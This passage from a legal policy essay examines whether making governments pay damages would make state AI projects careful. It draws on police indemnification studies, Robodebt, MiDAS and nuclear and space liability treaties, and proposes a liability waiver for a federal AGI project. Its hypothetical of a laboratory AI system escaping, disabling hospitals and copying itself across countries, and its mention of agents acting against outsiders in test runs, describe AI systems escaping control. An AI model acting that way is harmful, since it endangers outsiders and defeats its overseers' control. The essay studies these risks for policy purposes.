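Levinson summarized his main insight as "government responds to political, not market, incentives". That implies that nobody can work out a lawsuit's effect on a government from the size of the award. It supports the view that a legislature can't fine-tune an agency's caution by adjusting damages, but leaves open whether the agency would be more careful with liability than without it. Weil goes further, saying that liability is unlikely to sway officials at all.

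### What a lawsuit does besides moving money

Gilles (2001), in *In Defense of Making Government Pay*, replied that damages for police misconduct are an important deterrent. She focused on conduct so bad that even qualified immunity does not protect it. Because such conduct has no social value, she argued, courts needn't worry about deterring too much of it.

That part of her argument applies to version A of the hospital case, since nobody benefits when a laboratory ignores a binding safety directive. It doesn't apply to version B, because some risky AI tests are worth running and a rule that stopped them all would also do harm.

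Defenders of damages also point out that lawsuits reveal facts. The families' lawyers could demand internal emails and question officials under oath, and they might find an engineer's warning that the laboratory had left the system connected. Such documents could do more political damage than the award. Even a suit that fails can put facts on the public record. Judge Jenkins found that the government had failed to warn people near the Nevada tests, and his findings remained public after the Tenth Circuit reversed his decision.

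But a court that applies the discretionary function exception may dismiss a case before the lawyers see many documents, and the state secrets privilege could keep the most important ones out of the case. Settlements can be just as uninformative. According to *It's time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund's pockets*, by the anti-corruption group CREW, the Treasury processed more than 9,000 payments from the Fund in fiscal 2025 but withholds claimants' names and descriptions of the facts from its public database. The Treasury says privacy law requires this, and CREW is suing to challenge the policy. A voter who noticed a very large payment on the Energy Department's behalf would struggle to learn from the database what the laboratory had done.

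Embarrassment can deter only if it falls on a particular person, and a court case can identify that person by establishing who approved the live connection and what they knew. That helps if the official is still in office and the public disapproves of the choice. In a race with a rival state, though, an official might be able to defend a fatal shortcut as patriotic. Officials in a state without competitive elections have less to fear from voters, but they might still fear embarrassing their superiors.

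Damages might also matter because they strain budgets. Money spent on judgments can't be spent on things that win votes, so damages can hurt officials politically. *Defending Qualified Immunity* argues that public employers who pay for their employees' wrongs have a financial reason to train them to follow settled law. This argument is persuasive for a city police department but much weaker for a federal agency, because the Judgment Fund pays the damages instead of the agency's own budget.

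Personal liability would avoid that problem if the government didn't repay the official. Vladeck argues in *Damages as a Missing Deterrent* that a stronger system of damages suits would reduce constitutional violations by federal officers. But the hospital victims would be suing over carelessness, and Congress would have to amend the Westfall Act before they could sue an official personally for that. Even then, few people would supervise a dangerous laboratory if one mistake could bankrupt them, and no official could pay $1 billion.

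On balance, the replies show that liability can influence officials without affecting their budgets. But this influence depends on publicity, which a secret AI project can largely avoid. The replies are therefore most convincing for an open, civilian laboratory whose accident is widely known.

### Racing companies and conscientious officials

The comparison between companies and states assumes that companies respond reliably to damages, but companies racing to build AGI may not. In the worked example, the solvent company gains only $10 million overall from buying the isolation system, so it would not buy it if the resulting delay cost more than that.

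Suppose being first would bring a company $1 trillion. If the delay lowered its chance of being first by one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $10 million, which would cancel out the gain. This company is still maximizing profit and can pay for the accident in full. Weil grants that winner-take-all races may distort markets in ways that go beyond the risks companies impose on others.

Some AI executives may also care about things other than profit. A founder who believes a rival's AGI would be a disaster for humanity might accept any amount of damages to build AGI first, much as an official who fears a rival state might.

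Damages can restrain a company even if its leaders ignore them, because each judgment takes money it could have spent on computers and staff. Investors may refuse to replace that money, and an insurer may refuse to renew the company's cover. If the company keeps causing accidents, it may go bankrupt and have to stop. When the Judgment Fund pays the damages an agency owes, the agency can lose case after case and keep the same computers and staff. This difference is a better reason to distinguish companies from states than the claim that only companies seek profit.

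Public officials may also take care without any threat of liability. An official who weighed the full $1 billion of harm as heavily as a loss to the agency would buy the isolation system, and one who gave it half that weight would still reach the $500 million threshold. Many people who work in public safety presumably care about the public at least that much. AISI published a detailed account of its own failures in its test runs without a court order, although only after agents had acted against outsiders.

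A public-spirited official who sincerely believes that a rival's victory would lead to thousands of deaths may think it responsible to skip a precaution. Liability may be less likely to deter such an official, who already thinks they are protecting the public, but it might at least make them explain their estimate to a judge.

### Officials who are too careful

An official who gets the blame for accidents but little credit for progress may take too much care. Suppose the agency has bought the isolation system and could now spend another $15 million to cut the risk of an escape from 1% to 0.5%. That would be a waste of money, because it would prevent only $5 million of expected harm. But an official would still spend the $15 million if an escape would be as bad for them as losing $3 billion, since 0.005 × $3 billion = $15 million.

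If we ignore delay, the political cost of an escape would therefore have to be between $500 million and $3 billion for the official to make the right choice both times. The official would buy too little safety if it were lower and too much if it were higher. Levinson's point about unpredictability is strongest here, because a court can set the damages at exactly $1 billion but can't make the political cost fall within this range.

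Serkin would reduce what local governments pay for takings to keep them from being too cautious. He would also let them capture the benefits their actions bring to neighboring communities, and make them pay for the harm they do there. Whether similar discounts would make sense for AI depends on whether the $1 billion figure includes a small chance of a far worse catastrophe. If it doesn't, the average escape might cost $3 billion or more, and the extra $15 million would be well spent, even if the official who spent it didn't have that catastrophe in mind.

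### Compensation without deterrence

Even if lawsuits never changed an official's decision, they could still compensate families who lost someone. The essay *Compensation for Constitutional Torts* criticizes most discussions for focusing on deterrence and giving little attention to compensation "as a value independent of any incentive effect".

A state can often compensate victims more fully than a company can. If the developer with $400 million caused $1 billion of harm, its victims would get at most 40 cents for each dollar they lost. The United States could pay them in full because it can tax and borrow.

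Levinson also finds the usual fairness arguments for compensation contestable and incomplete, and he thinks that efficiency, judged by how private people behave, often favors withholding it. One reason is that people who expect full compensation may do less to protect themselves. A hospital certain of payment, for example, might spend less on backup systems. That could justify reducing a careless hospital's award, but it is a poor reason to refuse the patients' families, because the patients had no control over the hospital's computers.

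A more serious objection is that taxpayers would pay the damages, though they didn't choose the live connection and some of them voted against the government that did. *Defending Qualified Immunity* says the money for civil rights judgments comes from higher taxes or, more likely, from cuts to public services, which may hurt people who had nothing to do with the wrong. But taxpayers as a group get whatever benefit the AI project brings, and a few dollars each is a small loss compared with a death in the family.

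Victims are also taxpayers, so they help pay their own damages when they sue a government. In an accident the size of the hospital case, an Ohio family awarded several million dollars would contribute only a few dollars to its own award. The problem is much larger in a national catastrophe. Suppose an AI system cost each of 340 million Americans $10,000, or $3.4 trillion in all. The government could pay everyone $10,000 only by taxing or borrowing the same amount from the same people, leaving them no better off. Compensation would still help if the losses were uneven, because it would move money from people who had escaped harm to people who hadn't. It would be useless against a risk to human survival, and Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof in that case.

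This circularity doesn't apply to the Ontario families. They don't pay for the American project through their taxes or vote for the officials who run it, so paying them would shift the cost from outsiders to the country that took the risk. They have the strongest claim in fairness to American public money, but the FTCA excludes them.

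## What happened when governments had to pay

Most of the evidence on whether damages make officials more careful comes from American police departments, because people sue them often and public records laws require cities to disclose much of what they pay.

### Who paid for police misconduct

For *Police Indemnification* (2014), Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked 140 police agencies what they had paid out between 2006 and 2011 and how much of it had come from the officers themselves. She got usable answers for 44 large agencies and 37 smaller ones, which together employed about a fifth of the country's police. In the large jurisdictions, plaintiffs won or settled about 9,225 civil rights cases and received more than $730 million. Officers contributed in 0.41% of those cases and paid 0.02% of the money, or roughly $150,000. They paid none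 of the $3.9 million in punitive damages. In the smaller jurisdictions, no officer paid anything.

Governments covered the cost even where a law or policy forbade it, and even for officers they had fired or prosecuted. Some government lawyers warned that an officer might have to pay personally, which helped them get a smaller settlement or award, and the government then paid anyway. If a law made officials personally liable for AI accidents, the government could easily end up paying for them too.

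Schwartz then looked at whether the money came out of police budgets. *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz 2016) covered 100 jurisdictions, 62 of them with very large agencies. Half of the agencies contributed something, although scholars had mostly assumed that a city's general fund paid. Often the contribution cost the agencies nothing. Raleigh, North Carolina, for example, charges its police department for legal risk and then returns the money "dollar for dollar" in the department's budget. Allowing for arrangements like this, Schwartz estimated that lawsuits had no financial effect on at least 60% of the largest agencies.

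Albuquerque was an exception. Its police department paid an average of 6.66% of its budget into the city's risk fund, and the city was reluctant to make up the difference when claims pushed the charge higher. Someone else may also bear the cost, as in Chicago, which apparently cut back on lead paint screening to pay for police settlements.

Five officials whose agencies felt financial pressure from paying settlements out of their own budgets told Schwartz whether this changed what they did. Two said it encouraged them to prevent future claims. The other three, from state police forces in Minnesota, Illinois and Ohio, said they would train and supervise their officers just as carefully without that pressure. Five interviews are limited evidence, and officials have a reason to describe their agencies favorably, as Schwartz acknowledges. Still, the answers fit the possibility that liability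 influences some agencies but not others that were already trying to prevent harm.

### Insurers as regulators

Small towns can't absorb a large judgment, so they buy insurance or join a pool with other towns. The insurer then stands to lose money if the police misbehave. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, studied what insurers do about it, drawing on more than thirty interviews with insurers, lawyers, police chiefs and others, according to the legal review site Jotwell. He writes in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) that insurers help write policies on matters such as strip searches, pay for training simulators and audit departments. One insurer told him that she sent representatives incognito to bars where police officers drink, to listen to the gossip. Some insurers have pressed departments to dismiss officers, including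 chiefs.

Schwartz found that towns often did what insurers asked. An insurance pool covering 44 Idaho counties said it would cut their coverage from $3 million to $1 million unless their jails met eight requirements, such as always having at least two officers on duty. All but eight counties complied, and those eight seem to have lacked the staff or buildings to do so. Maywood, California, lost its insurance in 2010 and disbanded its police department of about sixty people. The Los Angeles County sheriff took over the patrols.

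A new jail rule or a dismissed chief is better evidence of changed behavior than the interviews about budgets, because an outsider can check it, but it doesn't show that fewer people got hurt. LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* covers the dispute over whether insurers improve policing, including an objection from the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz that the evidence that they do is weak.

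Rappaport notes that insurers handle some harms badly, such as wrongful convictions. These are rare and very expensive, and they may come to light decades after the police misconduct that caused them. Insurers have too few cases to estimate the risk, so they sometimes ignore it and sometimes overreact to the last big loss. As far as he could tell, they didn't even charge more to departments that failed to record interrogations, though recording is known to help.

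### Attempts to measure the effect

The most direct recent test is *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark, 2026), a working paper about Vallejo, California. Vallejo belonged to an insurance pool that set rates by payroll, so cities with badly behaved police paid the same rate as cities with good police. By 2017, settlements involving Vallejo's police made up more than 28% of everything the pool paid. The pool decided to raise the amount Vallejo had to pay before coverage began from $500,000 to $2.5 million. The city left in July 2018 for market-based insurance. Its yearly contribution rose from about $392,000 to $853,000, and reached $2.4 million by 2023–24. The city also appointed a risk manager.

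Clark used figures from 893 other California agencies to predict how many violent crimes Vallejo's police would have solved if nothing had changed. From about the eighth month after the switch, they solved roughly 30 more a month than predicted. They had averaged 34 a month before the switch. When Clark pretended that 248 other agencies had switched on the same date, only one showed a larger apparent effect.

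Much of the estimated gain of thirty comes from the model predicting a steep fall that never happened, since Vallejo's actual monthly count stayed roughly between 20 and 50 throughout. Clark ended the analysis in December 2019 partly because the model's later predictions were no longer plausible for a count of crimes. He also can't separate the effect of the insurance from that of the new risk manager.

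The study also did not measure misconduct directly. Outside complaints against officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019, which is encouraging but covers only two years. In February 2019, under the new insurance, Vallejo officers shot and killed Willie McCoy after finding him asleep in his car with a gun. The study gives some reason to think that a city reorganises its police when liability becomes expensive, but much less to think that its officers then harm fewer people.

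In *The Heat is On*, Bird and Shannon (2024) matched civil rights suits filed against North Carolina police agencies from 2003 to 2011 with records of traffic stops. After a new suit, agencies that had already faced up to three made 16% fewer stops per month than agencies that had never been sued, but the drop was statistically significant only for white drivers. Bird and Shannon found no sign that local politicians cut police budgets afterwards, so the agencies probably weren't reacting to lost money. They think a suit mainly threatens an agency's reputation.

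The agencies in that study responded by doing less, which doesn't necessarily mean they took more care. An AI laboratory that did the same might drop useful safety experiments along with dangerous tests.

Payouts are a poor guide to conduct, though it would be simpler to check whether they fall over time. In *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?* (2019), Ouss and Rappaport studied 23 years of claims against about 350 agencies with the same insurer. Lawsuits and payouts had risen over the previous decade while the number of claims had fallen. Ouss and Rappaport concluded that police behavior in their sample was not getting worse and that the public was reacting more strongly to the harm police did.

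Litigation that directly changes an institution may do more than a damages award, which leaves the institution to decide what to change, if anything. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, studied the threat of lawsuits that could force police departments to hire more minority officers. It found that the threat reduced killings of non-white civilians in the long run, and that departments were more diverse 25 years later.

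### The No FEAR Act

The US government has tried charging agencies for their own wrongs. In 2000 a jury awarded $600,000 to Marsha Coleman-Adebayo, an analyst whom the Environmental Protection Agency had discriminated against. Congress was unhappy that the Judgment Fund paid for such cases while the agencies responsible paid nothing. Since October 2003, the No FEAR Act has required agencies to repay the fund.

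The repayment obligation is fairly lenient. An agency has 45 business days after the Treasury's notice to repay the money or arrange to do so. If it does neither, the Treasury publicly reports the failure. Congress also said that agencies should not cut jobs or pay to cover the repayment, which is sensible but makes it harder to pass the loss on to anyone responsible.

Federal employees filed about 20,000 formal discrimination complaints in 2003 and about 15,000 in 2013, but nobody can work out from these totals what effect repayment had. The number had already been falling before the Act took effect. The Act also made agencies train their staff and publish their complaint figures, either of which could have reduced complaints. And agencies were already paying from their own budgets when they settled a complaint before it reached court, so the Act changed their costs in only a minority of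 cases.

### Robodebt

Two automated welfare systems come closer to government-built AI, although both were much simpler. The larger was Robodebt, which the Australian government used to try to recover welfare overpayments.

Benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six, when they earned nothing, the software would assume they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the government would demand some of the benefits back. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

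The scheme began in 2015 and expanded the following year. According to the judge who approved the first settlement, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Warnings and bad publicity did not stop the averaging. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that it might not be lawful. In 2017, newspapers reported on distressed recipients, the Senate held an inquiry, and tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish Carney's decisions, and the government didn't appeal against them but went on using averages for everyone else.

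Individual payments did not stop the scheme either, because they gave the government a cheap way to avoid a ruling that might help hundreds of thousands of people. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. It did much the same with Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized, but her lawyers kept the case going over a small amount of interest.

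In September 2019 the solicitor-general, the government's senior legal adviser on litigation, advised the government that the averaging was unlawful. On 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone, and on 27 November it conceded in Amato's case that her debt had no legal basis. The scheme therefore ended because the government was about to publicly lose a case about legality. Fear of a large bill may also have contributed, since lawyers had announced a class action in September. The two motives are hard to separate, because the government has to return money it collected on unlawful debts. In May 2020 it promised refunds of A$721 million.

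Compensation beyond the refunds did not end the scheme, which had already stopped when the government settled the class action for A$112 million in November 2020. After Labor won the 2022 election, it set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify. The commission's 2023 report showed how officials had kept the scheme going despite legal warnings. A later investigation found that twelve current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct a total of 97 times.

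The claimants' lawyers used the commission's evidence to argue that the earlier settlement was too low. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, more than four times the first amount, subject to court approval. Much of what was revealed about officials' conduct in Robodebt came from the commission's inquiry, which a change of government made possible, and the inquiry then made the lawsuit more valuable. This limits how far Robodebt supports the argument, made by defenders of damages, that lawsuits reveal what officials did.

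### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared information from workers and employers and treated discrepancies as fraud, often without anyone at the agency checking. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and ruled against those who didn't respond. Those workers had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a worker accused of fraudulently collecting $5,000 could owe $25,000 before interest.

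The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings that the system had made automatically and reversed 20,965 of them (93%). Penalties from the mistaken findings helped the fund that received them grow from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016.

Workers and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, asking for changes to the system. The agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review its past decisions, and it refunded about $21 million. Legislators banned fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy and later reduced the penalties. Criticism from the state's auditor and the press had also put pressure on the agency.

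Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had taken, sued for damages in September 2015, at about the time the automated findings stopped. Michigan argued for years that he had sued too late and that it had not consented to pay damages for violating its own constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. Under the ruling, courts should refuse damages only if the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The US Supreme Court now takes nearly the opposite approach to constitutional claims against federal officials. Michigan settled for $20 million three months after the ruling.

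By then the agency faced another class action, which accused it of demanding repayment of pandemic benefits from people whose appeals it had not yet decided. It later settled that case for $55 million. Seven years of being sued over the right to a fair hearing had not made the agency careful about providing one, though it began those collections before the 2022 ruling, when it could still hope to owe Bauserman nothing, and the pandemic had overwhelmed it with claims.

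*Bauserman* may have more effect on the next system. A Michigan official who buys fraud-detection software today knows that the state can owe damages if the software wrongly accuses people. Levinson doubted that the prospect of damages changes such decisions, and it is too early to say whether it will in Michigan.

### From police and welfare to a secret AI project

Of the defendants in these studies, very large cities that pay their own claims are the most like a federal AI laboratory, and Schwartz found that they were under the least financial pressure. Insurers had the clearest influence on small towns that depended on them. A laboratory's contractor might be in a similar position if the Energy Department stopped reimbursing it for judgments, because it would then need insurance. But the insurer would have to price a harm that is rarer and more expensive than a wrongful conviction, with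 almost no past cases to learn from.

An insurer's threat to withdraw coverage also works better when the insured body can close. Maywood could give up its police department because the sheriff could take over. A government that thinks it is racing a rival to AGI would be very unlikely to close its only laboratory because it lost coverage, and would probably cover the risk itself.

Robodebt and MiDAS were meant to save or recover money, so refunds and damages removed the reason for running them. An AGI project would not share this weakness. If officials want AGI for military advantage, paying $2 billion to the victims of the hospital case would not take away that advantage.

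Officials in both schemes also had to tell people about the debts. Hundreds of thousands of Australians received demands, and they could compare them, find lawyers and talk to journalists. Even so, stopping Robodebt took more than four years and a claimant whose lawyers kept the case going. People hurt by a secret AI system might not know whom to blame, and even if they did, the state secrets privilege could keep the evidence from them. The Australian inquiry also depended on a new government willing to examine its opponents' program. If both major parties had approved a secret laboratory, neither would gain much from an inquiry.

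The Australian experience is most relevant to version A of the hospital case, where officials might have to admit that the laboratory had broken a binding directive. That admission might stop the tests sooner than damages would, provided a judge let an outsider bring the case. In version B nobody broke a rule, so officials would have nothing illegal to admit.

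## Liability rules written for states, and other means of restraint

Under American law, the families in version B of the hospital case lose against the United States because officials broke no instruction and made a choice that the law protects. But governments have sometimes agreed in advance to pay for accidents of this kind, including those involving reactors and satellites, which can injure outsiders even when the operator is careful. These regimes differ in whether the state gives up its immunity, whether victims must prove fault, who pays, and whether compensation is capped.

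### Reactors and satellites

Two treaties cover civil nuclear accidents: the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mostly western European, and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the operator of a nuclear installation liable without proof of fault, and the operator can be a state. Article XIV of the Vienna Convention bars defendants from pleading immunity in suits under the treaty, and Article 13 of the Paris Convention has a similar rule for member governments. Neither article covers enforcement, so a victim can win a judgment against a state and still be unable to seize its property.

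In return, countries could cap operators' liability. The Vienna Convention originally let a country set the cap as low as $5 million per accident. A 1997 protocol raised that minimum to roughly $400 million for the countries that joined it, and the Paris Convention's minimum has been €700 million since 2022. A private operator must carry insurance, and its government covers any shortfall up to the cap. The Vienna Convention doesn't require a state to insure reactors it runs itself.

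A treaty like this for AI would help the Ontario families by removing both the immunity defense and the need to prove carelessness. However, they would normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, and the treaty would need to specify which country that is when an AI system based in one country does damage in another. The treaty might also not cover the laboratories that matter most. The 1997 protocol excludes installations used for non-peaceful purposes, and governments would probably want the same exclusion for military AI. Governments could also decline to join. The Soviet Union had joined neither convention when Chernobyl exploded, and the United States belongs to neither today, although it has joined a related treaty on supplementary compensation.

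The Space Liability Convention of 1972 makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, with no cap, even if a private company carried out the launch. For collisions in orbit, the claimant must prove fault. The treaty gives victims no right to sue. Their government presents the claim through diplomats, and if talks don't settle it within a year, either side can ask for a claims commission, whose decision is binding only if both have agreed that it will be.

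In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories. Nobody was hurt, but the search and clean-up cost about C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, mostly for costs beyond what its government would have spent anyway. The Soviet Union had accepted absolute liability by treaty, but in 1981 it agreed to pay only C$3 million, without admitting liability. This was about half of Canada's claim and a fifth of its costs.

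That is still better than Canada could expect under the general law of state responsibility, where it would have to prove that the United States failed to take reasonable care. A rule making states responsible for the AI systems they train would also end the argument about whether a contractor's mistakes count as the government's. Proving where an AI system came from would be harder than it was for Cosmos 954. The Americans had tracked the satellite before it fell, and pieces of it were lying on the ice. An AI system that has copied itself through several countries may leave no such evidence.

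### The Energy Department's nuclear indemnity

The contractor in the hospital case would have had a government guarantee if its accident had involved radiation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the Energy Department must indemnify its contractors for nuclear accidents, up to $10 billion, adjusted for inflation. Victims sue the contractor in federal court, mostly under state law, and the government pays. Courts cannot award punitive damages when the United States is paying. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary for damages above the cap, but no court can enforce that promise.

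Whether victims of a nuclear accident must prove fault can depend on a government decision. If the Secretary of Energy declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the defendants can lose several defenses, including lack of fault and governmental immunity. Nobody has ever made such a declaration. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decides for commercial reactors, declined to do so after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. An AI law that copied this arrangement would let the government decide, after its own accident, whether to make it easier for victims to win.

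The indemnity does ensure that there is money to pay victims. In 1990, landowners near Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant outside Denver, sued the companies that had run it over plutonium contamination, and they settled for $375 million in 2016. The government had indemnified the companies. A similar guarantee would let the hospital victims collect damages even if the operator had few assets of its own, but it would do little to make the operator careful. Congress seems to have noticed this problem with nuclear contractors, because in 1988 it authorized the department to fine those who break nuclear safety rules. For years, non-profit contractors, including the universities that ran some of the laboratories, did not have to pay these fines.

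### Asking Congress before and after

In 1976 the US government wanted to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress solved this in August, before the first injection, by having injured people sue the United States instead of the companies. They could use any theory that state law allowed against a manufacturer, including strict liability. Congress also removed the discretionary function defense for claims over what the manufacturers and other participants had done.

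About 45 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the program that December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. Around 4,000 people filed claims, and the government paid roughly $90 million. In 1978 it announced that people with the syndrome would not have to prove negligence, though they still had to show that the vaccine had caused their illness. Some suits went on well into the 1980s.

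Congress agreed to generous terms because the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without protection from liability. A company asked to build AGI for the government might be able to insist on similar terms. Hospitals and their patients have nothing to withhold, so nobody has to bargain with them before an accident.

People downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests, whose claims failed in *Allen v. United States*, waited decades for compensation. The tests began in 1951, and Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. The Act included an apology and paid $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties and developed certain cancers, without making them prove fault or causation. Uranium miners got $100,000. The money ran out in 2000, and for a time the Justice Department sent successful claimants what amounted to IOUs.

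The downwinders' payment was still $50,000 in 2024, although prices had more than doubled since it was set. By then the program had paid about $2.6 billion to some 40,000 people. In March 2024 the Senate voted 69 to 30 to renew and widen it. The House did not take up the bill, partly because of its cost, and the program lapsed in June. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large tax and spending law and raised the payment to $100,000. The law also covered, for the first time, people in New Mexico, where the army had exploded the first atomic bomb 80 years earlier. They have until the end of 2027 to apply.

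From 1953 to 1987, industrial solvents and other chemicals contaminated the drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. As many as a million people may have drunk it. Courts dismissed FTCA suits over the contamination, citing a state time limit, the bar on claims by service members and the discretionary function exception. The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 removed these obstacles. Anyone exposed for at least 30 days could sue for resulting harm, and had to show only that the water was at least as likely as not to have caused it.

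The Navy received more than 400,000 claims. It offered some claimants quick settlements of $100,000 to $550,000, depending on the illness and the length of exposure. By the end of 2025, the government had paid only a small share of the claims, and no suit had reached trial. Many of the people exposed died before the Act passed.

| Regime | Does the state give up its immunity? | Must victims prove fault? | Who pays? | Is there a cap? |
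|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and Vienna conventions | Yes, but not against seizure of its property | No | The operator, backed by its government | Countries may set one above a minimum |
| Space Liability Convention | Governments claim from each other | Not for damage on the ground | The launching state | No |
| Price-Anderson, for Energy Department contractors | Only after an official declaration | Often, unless there is a declaration | The contractor, with federal indemnity | $10 billion plus inflation |
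| Swine flu program | Yes | It depended on state law | The United States | No |
| Radiation Exposure Compensation Act | No, victims apply for a payment | No | The United States | Fixed sums |
| Camp Lejeune Justice Act | Yes | No, only causation | The United States | No, for suits |

The radiation and Camp Lejeune victims were numerous and organized, and veterans have supporters in both parties, yet Congress still took decades to act. Thirty bereaved families in Ohio and Ontario would have much less influence on Congress, and the Canadians among them couldn't vote in its elections.

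### A waiver for a federal AGI project

Congress could instead consent to suits when it first funds a project. The main terms might be these:

1. **Strict liability.** The United States pays for deaths, injuries and damage to property or computer systems caused by an AI system that it or its contractor develops, in any country and without proof of fault. Combat has separate rules.
2. **No discretionary function defense.** The government cannot escape by showing that officials made a policy choice.
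3. **Payment from the project's budget.** The Judgment Fund pays the victims at once, and the project repays it over ten years.
4. **Judges who can see secret evidence.** A federal judge reads the classified documents, and lawyers with security clearances argue for the victims. If the government still withholds something relevant, the judge presumes that it would have helped them.

These terms have precedents. The swine flu law allowed the first wherever state law did, and both that law and the Camp Lejeune Act contain versions of the second. Agencies already repay the Judgment Fund for discrimination awards. Lawyers with security clearances have represented prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

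Strict liability would make taxpayers pay for accidents nobody could have prevented, and for injuries in countries that would never do the same for Americans. It could also be very expensive. If the government released a model that anyone could download, the first term might make it pay for every crime strangers committed with it. The waiver should therefore cover only systems that are under the government's control or have escaped from it. Congress could add a cap, but that would leave the victims of the worst accidents uncompensated. It could also limit foreign claims to countries that offer Americans similar treatment, which Canada would probably agree to do.

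The first term, strict liability, largely answers the usual objection to the second, which is that judges would second-guess policy. A judge applying strict liability decides only whether the system did the damage, not whether speed was worth the risk. Some may still fear that the prospect of paying damages will make officials too timid, but Congress could reasonably decide that some timidity is welcome in people who test dangerous AI.

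The third term is the one meant to change behavior, and simple arithmetic shows how far it could. In the earlier example, a $10 million isolation system cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. If the project had to repay a share *s* of the damages, the isolation system would pay for itself when

0.02 × *s* × $1 billion ≥ $10 million, which means *s* ≥ 50%.

So even a half share would be enough. But with the $40 million cost of delay from the same example, the precaution costs $50 million, and a project that repays every dollar still saves only $20 million by taking it. The waiver would therefore work only when the laboratory is not in a race.

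Congress could also undo the third term by giving the project more money, as it can for any agency that has to pay its own damages awards. If Congress refused, managers might cut the safety staff first. Congress could forbid those cuts, but it would need someone to check that managers complied.

Courts have left decisions about security clearances mostly to the executive, so in cases involving secret evidence it would have a say in who may argue against the government. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms linked to his opponents. A standing panel of lawyers, cleared before any accident, would be harder to interfere with. The presumption against the government could let people with weak claims win whenever the truth was too sensitive to reveal. Requiring some independent evidence first, such as a hospital's network logs, would filter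 out most of these claims. Under strict liability, victims also need less secret evidence, since they don't have to prove what the directive required or who ignored it.

The hardest objection is that Congress can repeal the waiver. In *Lynch v. United States* (1934), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not cancel insurance contracts it had sold to soldiers, but added that it could withdraw the government's consent to be sued over them at any time. Congress might even repeal the waiver after an accident. When it protected the contractors who had carried out atomic weapons tests, the law covered suits already under way, and an appeals court upheld it.

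A treaty with Canada would make repeal harder. Congress could still override the treaty in American law, but the United States would then be breaching its obligation to Canada. Compensation contracts with hospitals would give the hospitals something closer to a property right. Both devices would discourage Congress from changing the rule but wouldn't prevent it. They would have the most effect if Congress were merely indifferent, and the least if it feared losing a race.

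In the hospital case, the waiver would give the Ohio and Ontario families the same claim in versions A and B. They would have to prove that the laboratory's system disabled the hospitals and that this caused the deaths. It would not matter whether a federal employee, a contractor's engineer or nobody had been careless. If the full $2 billion had to be paid, the project would owe the Treasury $200 million a year for ten years. For a project spending $20 billion a year, that is 1% of its budget, which its managers would notice but the project could easily absorb.

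### War torts

The waiver excludes combat, where a government would be most likely to use AI against people on purpose. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, proposed in a 2016 article that states should be liable for "war torts". She was responding to a gap in criminal law, since a war crime normally requires someone who acted willfully. If an autonomous weapon attacks a bus full of civilians and no commander intended or recklessly risked that, the attack may be a serious violation of the laws of war for which nobody can be convicted.

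Crootof proposed separating individual criminal responsibility from state liability, as domestic law separates crimes from torts. Prosecutors would still pursue people who used a weapon to commit a crime, while the state would pay for serious violations caused by its weapons. She argued that this would also give states a reason to build and deploy the weapons more carefully. In a 2022 article, she went further and proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war whatever weapon they used, even when the attack was lawful.

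The wider version would help more people, because a strike can lawfully kill civilians if the expected military gain is great enough. But critics could object that it would let states buy the right to kill civilians. Crootof's scheme would keep the existing prohibitions, so payment would not make an unlawful attack lawful, but a rich state might easily afford to pay.

Compensation would also be hard to collect. A state at war is unlikely to consent to an international tribunal that could make it compensate the other side's civilians. A state that did accept the rule would pay while its enemy did not. Crootof's proposal might therefore be easier to start as a national compensation scheme, but victims would then have to rely on the government that harmed them.

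### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

Weil doubted that officials would respond to liability at all, and said the public sector would probably need another approach, "law-following AI". O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, define this as AI agents that refuse to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". They most favor testing agents before the government uses them in positions of power, and keeping out those that fail.

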